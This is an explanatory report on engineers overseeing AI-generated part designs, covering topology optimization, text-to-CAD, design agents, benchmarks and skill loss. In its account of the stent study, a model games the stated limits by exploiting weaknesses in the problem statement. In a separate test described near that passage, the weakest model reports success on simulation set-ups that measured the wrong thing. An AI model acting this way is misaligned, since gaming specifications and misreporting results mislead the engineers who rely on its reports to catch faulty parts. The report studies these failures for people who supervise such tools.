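# Engineers as supervisors of AI-generated designs: skill loss and oversight risks

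## From drawing parts to supervising software that generates them

Mechanical design engineers decide the shape, material and dimensions of manufactured parts. They have long drawn the shapes themselves, first on paper and then in computer-aided design (CAD) software, but since the late 2010s commercial software has been able to propose them. The engineer states the loads, limits and goal, or types a request, and the software returns one or more candidate parts. The engineer then picks one, checks it and takes responsibility for it.

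Supervising design software is somewhat like watching an autopilot, and it raises two worries familiar from aviation. People may miss errors when they monitor reliable automation, and they may lose the ability to judge whether a task was done well once they stop doing it themselves. There is little direct evidence on either point from engineering, so much of the argument relies on evidence from aviation, medicine and programming.

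### From requirement to released part

A part begins as a set of requirements. For example, the hardware that attaches a car seat to the floor must hold in a crash, fit under a plastic trim and weigh as little as possible. To turn these requirements into something a factory can make, the design engineer works out which forces will act on the part, chooses a material and a manufacturing process, shapes the part around its neighbors, calculates whether it will hold, and sets tolerances (how far each dimension may stray from its intended value). The engineer often has to revise the shape several times after a failed calculation or a complaint from the machine shop. Colleagues review the design, prototypes are usually tested, and someone with the authority to approve the part "releases" it, which means the factory may make it.

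Geometry here means the exact three-dimensional shape of a part as stored in a CAD model. Most mechanical CAD models today are parametric, meaning they store a series of modeling steps governed by dimensions and relations, so changing one dimension rebuilds the rest. If an engineer places a bolt hole at the center of a plate and the plate later becomes wider, the hole moves to the new center. If the engineer had instead placed the hole 30 millimeters from the left edge, it would stay there and end up off-center. The two models look identical until the plate's width changes. Engineers call this difference in behavior design intent, and it depends on how the modeler built the part.

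A load case is one set of forces and supports that the engineer assumes the part will meet in use. For a seat bracket, one load case might be a belt pulling up and forward while the floor bolts hold; another might be a heavy passenger dropping into the seat. Engineers check whether the part survives using finite element analysis (FEA), which divides the part into many small pieces to calculate stress and deflection. The result applies only to the load cases entered, so a bracket that passes them all can still break under one that nobody considered.

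### Who makes the shape

Before CAD, engineers and drafters drew parts by hand. Computers began to take over the drawing in the 1960s, and for a long time two-dimensional CAD was an electronic version of the paper sheet. It was much easier to edit, but a person still placed the lines. Solid modeling replaced the lines with a three-dimensional body, and parametric modeling let engineers revise that body by changing its dimensions. Over the same period, the separate jobs of drafter, designer and engineer began to merge.

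Paulo Possobon, a mechanical design engineer, has worked through all of these changes. He trained at drafting boards, where one misplaced line could ruin a sheet. In *The Evolution of CAD Through a Design Engineer's Eyes* (Machine Design, August 2026), he recalls taking his first AutoCAD course in 2000 and encountering parametric modeling a few years later, when gear profiles that had taken him hours to draft took a few clicks. Simulation then became part of the CAD program. Now he enters loads, materials and spatial limits, and the software proposes the geometry. He reports that this cut one bracket's weight by about 27%, in hours rather than the weeks he would once have needed. The article is one engineer's recollection and includes no calculations, but the sequence of tools he describes matches the general history.

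With earlier tools, such as the drawing board and the parametric modeler, a person decides where the material goes and the tool records the decision. Generative design software, the most recent step, produces candidate geometry from loads, materials, limits and goals set by the engineer. It often relies on topology optimization, a method that calculates where to place material within a permitted space so that the part best meets a stated goal. Autodesk, one of the largest CAD vendors, released a generative design tool for its Fusion 360 program in 2018.

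In *Generative Design*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers who had used generative design tools on products ranging from small brackets to building structures. All six described much the same process. They defined objectives, parameters and constraints, let the tool generate designs, reviewed the results, and changed the inputs until they were satisfied. Then they selected a design and refined it by hand. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how widespread this way of working is. Still, the basic process designers described did not change after the first few interviews, and it closely matches the best-known industrial example.

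### The General Motors seat bracket

In May 2018 General Motors (GM) and Autodesk presented a redesigned seat bracket, the part that secures seat-belt fasteners to seats and seats to the floor. Autodesk describes the usual version as a boxy assembly of eight welded pieces. The new one is a single piece of 3D-printed stainless steel. GM's *Advanced Software Design Technology Leads GM to Lighter, More Efficient Vehicles* reports that it is 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original.

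Additive Manufacturing's *Why GM's Electric Future Is Also an Additive Future*, a trade-magazine article based on interviews at both companies, gives the fullest description of how the engineers produced the design. They began with "hard points", the regions where the part must have material in a particular shape, such as the attachments to the floor and the seat buckle, and added the static loads at those points. Next they entered the surrounding components (the floor, the seat, the plastic trim) as keep-out zones, where the software may not put material. Finally they described the printing setup, including the build orientation and any extra material needed for machining afterward. They asked for the lowest mass that would still meet GM's requirements, although they could have asked for maximum stiffness.

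The software returned about 150 designs. Kevin Quinn, GM's director of additive design and manufacturing, said that with the traditional method, engineers would adjust the previous bracket, produce two or three versions and perhaps save 5% of the mass. GM considered appearance, ease of manufacture and simulation results as well as weight, and the design it picked was not the lightest.

The headline figures come from the two companies, and Autodesk's announcement includes no test data to support them. They also compare a single printed part with a welded assembly of eight parts, so some of the gain may come from printing the bracket and combining its parts rather than from the shape the software generated. The bracket was a proof of concept. When Additive Manufacturing wrote about it, the part was entering a second round of design and seemed likely to be used in motorsport before any consumer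 car.

Generated parts can also be hard for the supervising engineers to check. In Autodesk's announcement, a senior vice president promised engineers hundreds of "ready-to-manufacture" options. But Mike Grau, an Autodesk engineer stationed at GM, told Additive Manufacturing that it was "very tricky" to put such latticed structures through a crash simulation, and that the whole industry had this problem. For a part that holds seat belts, a crash is presumably the load case that matters most. The engineers had defined the problem in static loads, so they still had to do the harder crash check after the software had finished.

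### Written requests and design agents

Generative design of the 2018 kind still required an engineer to enter each load and keep-out zone. Text-to-CAD, in which a model or agent turns a written request into a CAD model, requires less input. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a system can take a sentence or a sketch, write a parametric modeling script or create the three-dimensional model directly, and then revise it using topology optimization and strength checks. Other agents can run the simulation, which includes cleaning up the geometry, setting the supports and loads, and interpreting the result. The same system may therefore propose the part and supply the evidence that it is strong enough.

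Commercial versions arrived in the spring of 2026. In April, Autodesk (2026) connected Fusion to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications operate outside software. The trade magazine DEVELOP3D (2026) summed up the result as "natural language in and geometry out" in *'Claude for CAD' arrives with Blender and Autodesk Fusion connectors*. Krenisky (2026), writing for Autodesk in *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, presents the connection as useful even to people who have never used CAD, who could describe an idea and get a first model to refine. This is a sales pitch and includes no measurements, but it points to a supervisor who, unlike GM's engineers, has never built the kind of model he or she must judge.

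Most companies have not gone nearly that far. For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) conducted 33 interviews at 28 companies, including NASA, GE Vernova and Autodesk. They distinguish copilots, which make suggestions when asked, from agents, which choose and sequence tools to reach a goal. Most of the companies were not deploying fully autonomous agents. Where they used agents at all, they confined them to narrow workflows, had people validate the output and kept engineers accountable. The sample is small and not random, and it leans toward firms already active in the field, so the typical manufacturer may well be further behind.

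### Grosser's forecast

In *The Intelligent Workflow* (2025), Adam Grosser, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, makes perhaps the broadest claim about where this leads. He divides engineering history into three eras. Before the 1980s, many specialists worked on one product. In the digital era, a single engineer could own a whole workflow but still operated the tools step by step. In the coming era, he argues, one engineer will direct many AI agents and "supervise, validate, and orchestrate" their work. In design, the engineer will curate constraints and choose among optimized alternatives instead of drawing geometry.

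Grosser argues that if software can produce thousands of candidate designs and screen them with surrogate models (fast learned approximations of slow physics simulations), the bottleneck shifts from making shapes to deciding which goals matter, which limits are negotiable and which load cases are fragile. He also warns that generated parts can satisfy every visible constraint but violate a hidden one, such as fatigue life, and that faster iteration then raises the chance of shipping a mistake.

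The GM bracket and Saadi and Yang's interviews fit this picture well, but Grosser's thesis is a forecast, and he offers no data on how engineers now divide their time between drawing and judging. He draws on a year of interviews without saying how many he conducted. Many of his examples are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and his references are mostly company pages and blogs. His claim that the engineering cycle is shrinking "from months to minutes" is best read as an ambition.

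### How many engineers use these tools

The most useful independent figure comes from a reader survey by the trade magazine Digital Engineering at the end of 2025. Albright (2025), in *Engineering Technology Outlook 2026*, reports that 12% of the 194 respondents used generative design, down from 16% a year earlier, while a third used AI or machine learning of any kind. Albright suggests that new AI features in ordinary CAD may be making generative design less prominent as a separate product. With so few respondents, the drop could also be due to chance.

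Vendor surveys report far higher numbers. SimScale, which sells cloud simulation software, commissioned a survey of 350 senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Germany. *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (SimScale, 2026) reports that 79% used AI copilots in design and CAD work and another 11% used agents, but 80% described their AI programs as pilots and only 9% as mature. These figures probably differ from Albright's largely because of who answered and what counted as use. An executive can truthfully report that a large company uses AI when one team is trying out an assistant. SimScale also has an interest in the results, and its report urges readers to buy the kind of infrastructure it sells. One finding runs against that interest, which is that 71% of the organizations required human review of all AI output. Most of them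 therefore already have the supervisory job on paper.

Other surveys measure AI use more broadly. *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a survey by the online calculator publisher Omni Calculator, counts AI of any kind, so its 86% figure is little evidence of how many engineers generate parts with AI. Only 6% of the engineers trusted AI results without hesitation, and 52% checked them with rough hand calculations.

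AI use varies just as much in neighboring professions. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) reports that 73.9% of 119 industrial designers had used AI on their latest project. Across all three professions in the survey, the odds of using AI on a physical product were about a quarter of those on a digital one. ChatGPT was the leading tool, and 43% of the sample worked in Iran. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported a vendor survey of 1,000 building and construction professionals that put AI use at 27%.

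Together, the surveys suggest that many engineers now use AI for some task, but far fewer use generative design software to produce geometry, perhaps one in eight among readers of a specialist magazine. That estimate predates the spring 2026 releases and may already be too low.

### What supervision involves

In a supervisory role, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it, and accepts, corrects or rejects its output. Researchers studying such roles in other fields have named two ways that checking goes wrong. Automation complacency means checking automated output too little because it has usually been right, as when an engineer who has seen forty sound brackets skims the stress plot of the next one. Automation bias means following automated output over other evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing a problem the system did not flag.

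Two more terms concern the supervisor's ability. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which could happen to Possobon. Skill formation is learning an ability for the first time, and it may fail if the tool does the work that beginners used to learn from. A graduate who has only ever typed requests for brackets runs this risk, and would have no earlier competence to recover.

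Designing a generated part takes five steps: setting the problem, generating options, choosing one, checking it and approving it. At GM, engineers set the hard points and loads, the software generated the shapes, and the engineers chose one and took it into simulation. Approval for a production car would have come last. Errors can enter at any step, and early ones carry through to later steps. If GM's engineers had left out a load case at the start, all 150 brackets would have been designed without it, and choosing carefully among them would not have revealed the mistake.

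## How the software generates geometry and what it leaves out

Topology optimizers calculate a part's shape from the forces on it, while text-to-CAD models generate one using what they learned from examples of text and code. An optimizer usually solves the problem it receives, so its errors tend to come from whatever the engineer left out. A text-to-CAD model can return a part that does not match the request, even when the request is complete and correct.

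### Topology optimization as a calculation

The engineer marks out the space the part may occupy, and the software divides it into small elements, often hundreds of thousands of them. Each element has a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The classic goal is the stiffest part that a given amount of material allows. In symbols, the software looks for the densities that

minimize c = FᵀU

subject to KU = F and Σ vₑxₑ ≤ V.

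F lists the forces on the nodes, the points where elements meet, and U lists how far each node moves. The stiffness matrix K, which depends on the densities, links the two. The equation KU = F means that the part deforms until its internal resistance balances the forces. FᵀU multiplies each force by the movement at the same node and adds up the results. Engineers call this sum, c, the compliance, and it is low for a stiff part. If a single force of 1,000 newtons pushes its node down by 0.2 millimeters, c is 200 newton-millimeters, and a redesign that halves the deflection halves c. In the volume limit, vₑ and xₑ are the volume and density of element e, and V is the total volume of material allowed, perhaps 30% of the space.

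A density of 0.5 makes sense in the calculation but not in a factory, which cannot make half-solid steel. The software therefore needs a reason to push each element toward solid or empty. The most common method gives an element of density x the stiffness

E(x) = Emin + x^p (E0 − Emin).

E0 is the stiffness of the solid material. Emin is a tiny stiffness given to empty elements so that the equations stay solvable. The exponent p is a penalty, usually 3. With p = 3, an element at half density has half the mass of a solid one but only about one eighth of the stiffness, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The same mass provides more stiffness in solid elements, so most in-between densities disappear as the optimization proceeds.

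The software reaches the answer by repeating a loop, which usually starts with the same density everywhere.

1. **Analysis.** A finite element analysis solves KU = F for the current densities.
2. **Sensitivity.** The software calculates how much c would change if each element became slightly denser: ∂c/∂x = −p x^(p−1) (E0 − Emin) uᵀku. Here u holds the movements of that element's own nodes, and k is its stiffness matrix for a material of unit stiffness. The result is largest where the element deforms most. Every term comes from the analysis in step 1, so one simulation per load case gives the sensitivities of all the elements at once.
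3. **Update.** Elements with a high return on their volume gain density and the others lose it, by a limited amount per round, with the total held at V.
4. **Filter.** The software averages each element with its neighbors within a set radius. Without this step, the result often breaks up into a checkerboard of solid and empty elements that the analysis wrongly treats as stiff, and a finer mesh produces ever finer struts.

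The loop stops when the densities barely change. The penalty also creates many local solutions, so a different starting point or mesh may lead to a different layout. The engineer gets a good design, with no guarantee that it is the best one. The result is a set of densities rather than a CAD model, so someone or another program has to turn it into smooth surfaces.

Commercial generative design tools add several things to this loop. GM's engineers asked for the lowest mass that met their requirements, so mass was the goal and stiffness or stress became a limit. Tools may also repeat the search for each combination of material and manufacturing method. Three metals and three methods make nine studies, and saving a few shapes from each produces dozens of candidates. The tools represent manufacturing methods as geometric rules. A casting must have no undercuts that would trap it in the mold,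 a milling cutter must be able to reach every surface, and a printed surface may overhang only so far (often about 45 degrees) before it needs support.

### What the optimizer cannot know

Suppose an engineer optimizes a wall bracket only for a vertical load. The most efficient shape for the arm is a tall, thin blade, perhaps 40 millimeters tall and 5 millimeters thick. Bending stiffness grows with the cube of the dimension along the force but only in proportion to the dimension across it, so the blade is 64 times stiffer against a vertical force than against the same force from the side. The sideways force also produces eight times the stress. If a forklift hits the bracket from the side, the arm may fold under a small fraction of the load it was meant to carry.

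The optimizer worked correctly for the load it was given. Under a purely vertical load, material that would brace the arm sideways hardly deforms, so its sensitivity is close to zero and the update step removes it. If the engineer had entered the sideways blow as a second load case, the software could have minimized a weighted sum of the two compliances and would have kept some of the bracing.

The shape produced by the classic calculation also doesn't depend on the size of the load. Doubling the force doubles every movement and so quadruples c for every possible layout, which leaves the ranking of layouts unchanged. For a fixed amount of material, the stiffest bracket for 10 newtons has the same shape as the stiffest bracket for 10,000. The organic-looking result therefore doesn't show whether the part is strong enough. Checking strength requires a stress limit or a separate calculation.

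Other omissions follow from the same equations:

- **Buckling.** A slender strut in compression can suddenly bow outward at a load its material could otherwise carry, and KU = F does not include this effect. Halving the diameter of a round strut cuts its stiffness along its length to a quarter, which the optimizer takes into account, but cuts its buckling load to a sixteenth, which it does not.
- **Fatigue.** Cracks from repeated loading usually start at a notch or sharp corner. Compliance adds up deformation over the whole part, so one sharp corner barely affects it.
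- **Assembly access.** The model contains no wrench. Unless the engineer reserves space for one, a strut may run straight across the front of a bolt.
- **Manufacturing defects.** Every solid element has perfect material in it. Real castings contain gas pores, and real prints can have poorly fused layers.

Engineers can model each of these, and some commercial tools let them include several as constraints. But someone has to think of the problem, supply the data and accept a slower calculation.

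The same weakness shows up in a recent test of Tosca, a commercial optimizer from Dassault Systèmes. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, used it on a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. They ran its shape optimization, which moves the surface of an existing part instead of finding a new layout, and told it to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. That stress target improved by 39%, and Tosca's own progress curve would have looked excellent throughout. But strain built up in fixed patches just outside the target area, until the worst point reached about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The material model held stress constant above the highest strain in the data, so a stress target could not reflect the extra strain. The measure the researchers cared about, a high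 percentile of the strains in the stent's bends, improved by 10% at the third simulation and then drifted. They chose Tosca's settings themselves and note that an expert might well do better.

### How a language model makes a part

Early AI tools for 3D modeling typically turned a picture into a mesh, a surface of small triangles. According to *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026), this gives a shape but not a properly dimensioned part, and newer tools generate the CAD steps instead. A language model might use CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, to write a short program that draws a rectangle, extrudes it into a plate and cuts four holes. The CAD system's geometry kernel, which computes exact shapes, then runs the program and produces the solid.

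This is an improvement because the result has exact dimensions and an engineer can edit it. But the kernel builds whatever the program specifies, including any errors. Suppose an engineer asks for a plate that takes four M6 bolts, which are 6 millimeters in diameter. The usual clearance hole for an M6 bolt is 6.6 millimeters. If the model writes 6.0 instead, the kernel cuts holes that the bolts will not pass through freely, and the plate looks the same on screen as a correct one.

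Whole parts can come out at the wrong scale for a similar reason, since CAD software zooms to fit whatever it displays. *claude a wonder in the kitchen* (2025), a Duke University blog post, describes a round part 7.9 centimeters across that the writer drew with Claude's guidance and ordered in laser-cut brass. The pieces arrived at half the size needed. For the second attempt, the writer asked Claude how to verify the measurements before exporting. This is only one anecdote about a hobby project with an older model, but any CAD user can recognize the error.

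Tolerances are harder still, because a solid model has one nominal size for each feature and the allowed deviation belongs in an annotation or drawing. An AI model can produce a bore of exactly 50 millimeters without recording that a bearing must fit there to within a few hundredths of a millimeter.

Requests are also often incomplete. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), most text-to-CAD systems treat the user's prompt as a fixed specification and try to repair failures afterward. If the prompt gives no wall thickness, the program still needs a number, so the model supplies one. The paper proposes an agent that checks the description for gaps and errors before any code is generated. Without such a step, the engineer receives a finished part whose geometry doesn't show which dimensions came from the request and which came from the model.

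### Agents that simulate their own designs

An agent can also simulate the part it has made and try again. The stent study is probably the best demonstration so far, because the researchers gave an agent and Tosca the same part and the same number of simulations.

The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could set about 1,650 values in a CAD description of the stent, from overall proportions to small bumps on the edge of each bend. In each round it submitted up to three designs with its reasons and predictions. A separate pipeline built each design, meshed it and simulated the balloon expansion, which took about two hours. The agent then read the strains at every named bend and could analyze the full results with its own code. The agent was limited to 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

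The agent lowered the strain measure by 32% for $19 of model use, while Tosca lowered it by 10%. The agent did so mainly by changing proportions, which a surface optimizer cannot do. It added metal at the tips of the bends and made the straight legs a fifth longer. Tosca did much better when it started from a design the agent had already improved, and the two together reached 20%.

Starostina and colleagues also tested whether the agent used the simulation results. They shuffled the strains between bends, so that the numbers looked plausible but pointed to the wrong places. The agent then predicted high strain where the shuffled numbers put it, and no longer aimed its changes at the bends that were actually most strained. This suggests that it was using the data and not just general knowledge about stents. It also means that an agent with wrong simulation results will confidently try to improve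 the wrong part of the design.

The researchers also tested an earlier design by the agent in a more detailed simulation that included crimping and material damage. The design had scored 25% better than the original in the simpler simulation, but in the detailed one it was only 14% less strained. Nobody has reported making the stent, and the researchers ran the agent on it only twice.

The study also records some errors that would be easy to miss in a finished design. When the researchers removed the physical description from the prompt and left only the numbers, the model moved a link away from a bend near one of the supports. This avoided an artifact of how the simulation held the stent but did not improve the design. In other trials, the model lengthened the stent, which reduced its shortening as a percentage without any real benefit, so the researchers rewrote the limit in absolute terms.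 In both cases, the model exploited a weakness in the problem statement, much as a topology optimizer would.

People still set up the simulation, for good reason. In a separate test, six language models wrote a set-up for a simple bar with a known best answer. Five produced a working study in most sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that ran but measured something other than what was intended, and then reported success. An engineer who saw only the final report and a stress plot would have little reason to doubt the result.

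### Surrogate models

To build a surrogate model, engineers run many finite element analyses, then train a statistical model, often a neural network, to predict the results from the geometry. A prediction can take a fraction of a second instead of hours, which makes Grosser's vision of screening thousands of candidates feasible. Starostina and colleagues mention existing agents that use surrogates to shape cars, and others that combine surrogates with finite element analysis to design electric motors.

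A surrogate is reliable only near its training examples. If it was trained on brackets between 3 and 8 millimeters thick, it will still return a stress value, and perhaps a smooth stress plot, for a bracket 1.5 millimeters thick, even if none of the training brackets was thin enough to buckle. Complex parts are hard to cover with enough examples. The stent had 1,650 adjustable values and only 15 simulations, far too few to fit a useful surrogate to the whole design.

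Screening many designs with a surrogate also tends to make the top-ranked one look better than it is. If 1,000 candidates all have the same true peak stress, and the surrogate's estimates scatter randomly around it with a standard deviation of 5%, the lowest estimate will be about 16% too low, because choosing the lowest of 1,000 estimates selects a large error. With 10 candidates, it will be about 8% too low. Real errors are less regular and real candidates differ, but in general, the more designs a surrogate screens, the more of the top-ranked design's apparent advantage comes from random error.

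### Benchmark scores in autumn 2026

*BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 out of 1 on BenchCAD 2.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, where Fable 5.1 had scored 0.444. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on the benchmark's standard agent software. The 100 core cases include wiring circuit boards as well as rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings, so the scores do not measure mechanical design alone. Stevenson attributes the improvement to better geometric reasoning and to the ability to inspect, revise and rerun work. He expects brackets, adapters and enclosures to become routine, while the difficulty shifts to explaining what one wants and checking whether the result is fit for purpose.

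What counts as correct varies a great deal between benchmarks. The original version of *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), introduced in May, contains 17,900 parts, and its project page gives volume overlap with a reference part as the measure. Overlap is a poor guide to function. In a plate of 100 by 60 by 10 millimeters, four 6-millimeter holes make up about 1.9% of the block's volume, so a plate with no holes overlaps the correct one by about 98%, even though it can't be bolted to anything.

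A blog post from *BenchCAD* (2026) described this pattern in last spring's models. The outlines were almost always roughly right, but threads and fillets were missing and draft angles were zero. A fillet is a rounded corner that spreads stress, and a draft angle is the slight taper that lets a casting leave its mold. Both are small on screen, but without them a part can crack or be impossible to manufacture. BenchCAD has since moved to harder, agent-based tasks, and Fable 5.2's score suggests that many of these failures are becoming less common.

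*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) gives more detailed results for slightly older models. Its 100 tasks require an editable model in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. The benchmark scores the shape and the individual dimensions separately, then combines the scores so that a zero on either gives zero overall. Chen, Xia and Mao work at gNucleus AI, a company in this field. As of September 24, before Fable 5.2, the best of 13 systems was Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at 61.0% overall. GPT-6 Astra reached 56.9% and Fable 5.1 reached 56.8%, but with one run per task, these differences may not mean much.

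The kind of task mattered more. Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% on rebuilding parts from dimensioned drawings. The best score for building parts from text was 55.5%, by Fable 5.1, and the best for building a part and then producing an edited version was 44.4%, by Astra. The task sets differ, so these scores do not prove that drawings are easier to work from than text. But the pattern fits with how engineers work, since a drawing already contains the decisions that a written request may leave open.

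Two parts from this benchmark show why shape and dimensions need separate checks. One is a flat plate with 18 openings and 86 specified dimensions. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero on it, eight of them because at least 12 dimensions were wrong or missing. Fable 5.1 was almost perfect. The other is a connector with a fork at each end and 44 specified dimensions. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, got all 44 dimensions right, but their shape score was only 0.265 out of 1.

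A part can look right and still get a low shape score, because the volume component drops to zero at an error of 1%. The benchmark's default tolerance for dimensions is also 1%, which is fairly lenient by engineering standards. On a 50-millimeter bearing bore, it allows an error of half a millimeter, roughly twenty times what a normal fit allows, so even a perfect score would not show that the bearing fits.

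Across all 13 systems, 393 attempts (30%) scored zero. In 359 of them, the system delivered a file that failed the shape or dimension checks. Crashes and missing files, which a supervisor would notice at once, were rare. Astra averaged about 14 minutes and $3 per task, so an engineer could collect more candidates in a morning than anyone could check properly in a week.

### Function and behavior

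*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) notes that CAD benchmarks rarely test whether a part can be built and used. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to test function, using models that are now out of date. The success rates probably understate what current systems can do, but the kinds of error those models made are still useful for a supervisor to know.

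*CAD-bench*, a benchmark from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is separate from the similarly named BenchCAD. It has 17 tasks and tests gearboxes in a motion simulation. In 96.9% of attempts, agents mostly using versions of GPT-5.4 produced a right-angle gearbox that the software could build, but the average score for function was 4.0%. For a matching bolt and nut, the figures were 93.8% and 7.1%.

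For example, two gears with 20 and 40 teeth and a module of 2 millimeters need shafts 60 millimeters apart. The module is a standard measure of tooth size, equal to the pitch diameter divided by the number of teeth. At 59 millimeters the teeth collide and the gears will not turn, even if each gear is flawless and the assembly looks convincing in a still picture. Other typical errors in *CAD-bench* included misplaced holes, parts in the wrong position and threads with an invalid profile.

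The second benchmark, *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), tests what happens after the first version of a part. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, and 58.1% of those solids broke at least one stated engineering or manufacturing requirement. The models had no chance to inspect and correct their work, which today's agents do routinely.

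One flanged part was fine until someone changed it, because the program had linked the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes to the radius of the flange when they should have been independent. At the smallest flange radius, the peak stress was 3.43 megapascals, about three times the 1.15 megapascals in the correct part. This is the same design intent problem as the off-center bolt hole, but no person built this model, so there is no modeler who might remember why the dimensions were linked.

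Singh and colleagues found the same difficulty when models edited existing parts. The models succeeded in 247 of 248 cases when adding a separate body, but in 40% to 46% of cases when the part's history involved joins, cuts or multiple bodies. Most engineering work involves changing existing products, so the ability to edit parts may matter more than the ability to create them from nothing.

They also ran finite element analysis on the generated parts. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts. In another 573, the part could not be meshed or the supports and loads could not be placed. In 554 more, the solver finished normally but the result violated an engineering limit or disagreed with the reference part, so a completed simulation was weak evidence that the part behaved as it should.

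### Products and physical trials

Vendors are putting these abilities into ordinary CAD software. Grabowski (2026), in *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, writes that the industry "has exploded" with assistants and text-to-geometry generators. Autodesk connected Fusion to Claude, while PTC's cloud-based program Onshape lets engineers use AI to write code in FeatureScript, its own modeling language, instead of asking for one part. Begg (2026), in *Design Brief*, describes this as a way to build reusable tools for common design tasks, and Wong (2026), in *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?*, sees prompted code as groundwork for further automation. Supervisors can review reusable code once and carefully, but an error they miss will appear in every part the tool makes.

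Engineers also do not need to wait for a vendor. *Design physical products with AI* describes text-to-cad, a free, open-source project from earthtojake that lets general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code generate CAD files, produce drawings and check whether a part can be manufactured.

Some AI-designed objects have passed the most basic test of working once built. In July 2026, PC Gamer's *ai did a surprisingly good job with designing a rack* covered a three-tray rack for computer boards that Claude Fable designed and an Anthropic employee printed and assembled. In November, Diode Computers built three working electronic prototypes from the model's designs, including a speakerphone, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). Stevenson adds that the model designed 3D-printable enclosures and kept track of clearances and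 the fit between circuit board and case.

These are selected successes, and the rack and the Diode project both involve Anthropic. Still, they show that current models can get real parts to fit together, despite the doubts the spring benchmarks might have raised. But a rack or a speakerphone case carries almost no load, and a mistake can be fixed by reprinting the part. For a seat bracket, the main concerns are crash loads, fatigue and material defects, which none of these trials or benchmarks covers.

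### Which errors show on screen

The table lists typical errors for each kind of tool and what an engineer could see in the finished model or its plots.

| Tool family | Typical error | Visible on screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Topology optimization | Weak against a load that nobody entered | Partly. A thin section shows, but the stress plot looks fine |
| Topology optimization | A strut buckles or a corner cracks from fatigue | Partly. Slender struts and sharp corners show, the failure load does not |
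| Topology optimization | No room for a wrench | Yes, if the display includes the neighboring parts and the tool |
| Topology optimization | Pores or poorly fused layers in the finished part | No. The model contains only perfect material |
| Text-to-CAD | Missing hole, thread or fillet | Yes, if the engineer looks for that feature |
| Text-to-CAD | Wrong dimension, scale or tolerance | Rarely, without measuring or reading the annotations |
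| Text-to-CAD | A dimension controls the wrong feature | No, until someone changes the dimension |
| Design agents | Parts of an assembly collide or fail to move | Rarely in a still view, often in a motion simulation |
| Design agents | The simulation measures the wrong thing, or the design exploits a flaw in it | No. The plots and the report look normal |
| Surrogate models | Wrong prediction for a part unlike the training examples | No. The estimate looks like any other |

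## Setting the design problem and choosing a result

Before anyone checks a generated part, the engineer has decided what problem to give the software and which of the resulting designs to develop. In the few studies of these decisions, people who knew how to design a bracket mostly failed to describe one correctly to the software, and people choosing among generated designs often changed their choice when they saw a picture.

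### How experienced users set up a problem

Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers, all with more than five years of general design practice. Three had used their generative tool for over three years. The designers' inputs include the loads, any weight limit, and a safety factor, which is the material's strength divided by the highest stress the engineer will allow.

Some of these numbers come from building codes or customers. The designers estimated many of the others. One calculated an upward force as mass times acceleration and approximated how far the part would deflect when it hit the ground. Another deliberately guessed high on how much weight a stronger product would need.

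The arithmetic in such an estimate is easy, but the assumptions are hard to get right. Suppose a 2-kilogram device falls and the floor stops it at 50 times the acceleration of gravity. The force is 2 × 50 × 9.81, or about 980 newtons. But the 50 is a guess about the floor and the casing, and on concrete it could be several times higher. The direction is also a guess, and a device that lands on a corner loads its frame quite differently from one that lands flat. The software calculates with a single force of 980 newtons in one direction and does not account for either uncertainty.

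One designer wanted a part that could survive shaking and a fall from a building, but the tool accepted only static loads, which are forces that stay constant. Not knowing what forces the mounting points would experience, the designer entered six separate loads at every hole to make them strong. This is a sensible workaround, but it leaves out how the force changes over time. When a part is shaken near its natural frequency, the vibration builds up, and the stress can be many times what a constant force of the same size would cause. Engineers have to judge whether the six static loads are a good enough substitute, and the tool's output doesn't test this.

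Setting up the problem usually takes more than one attempt. One designer went through 37 rounds of inputs before being satisfied. Early rounds often exposed mistakes. One interviewee realized from a first study that it left out some of the forces. Another sometimes got a solid block back, did not know why, and tried lowering some numbers. The designers also learned which limit mattered most, and in some cases a single minimum thickness determined the whole design.

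This kind of learning depends on the result looking odd. A solid block prompts the engineer to recheck the inputs, but a slim, plausible bracket produced by a missing load does not. So the 37 rounds may be good evidence that the designer was persistent, but little evidence that the final list of loads was complete.

All six designers also described ways they influenced how the part looked, including changing the loads and the safety factor. Saadi and Yang note that the effect of such workarounds on performance is unclear. The workarounds also create a problem for anyone who reviews the file later, because some of the loads in it may have been chosen for appearance and may not be the ones the part has to carry.

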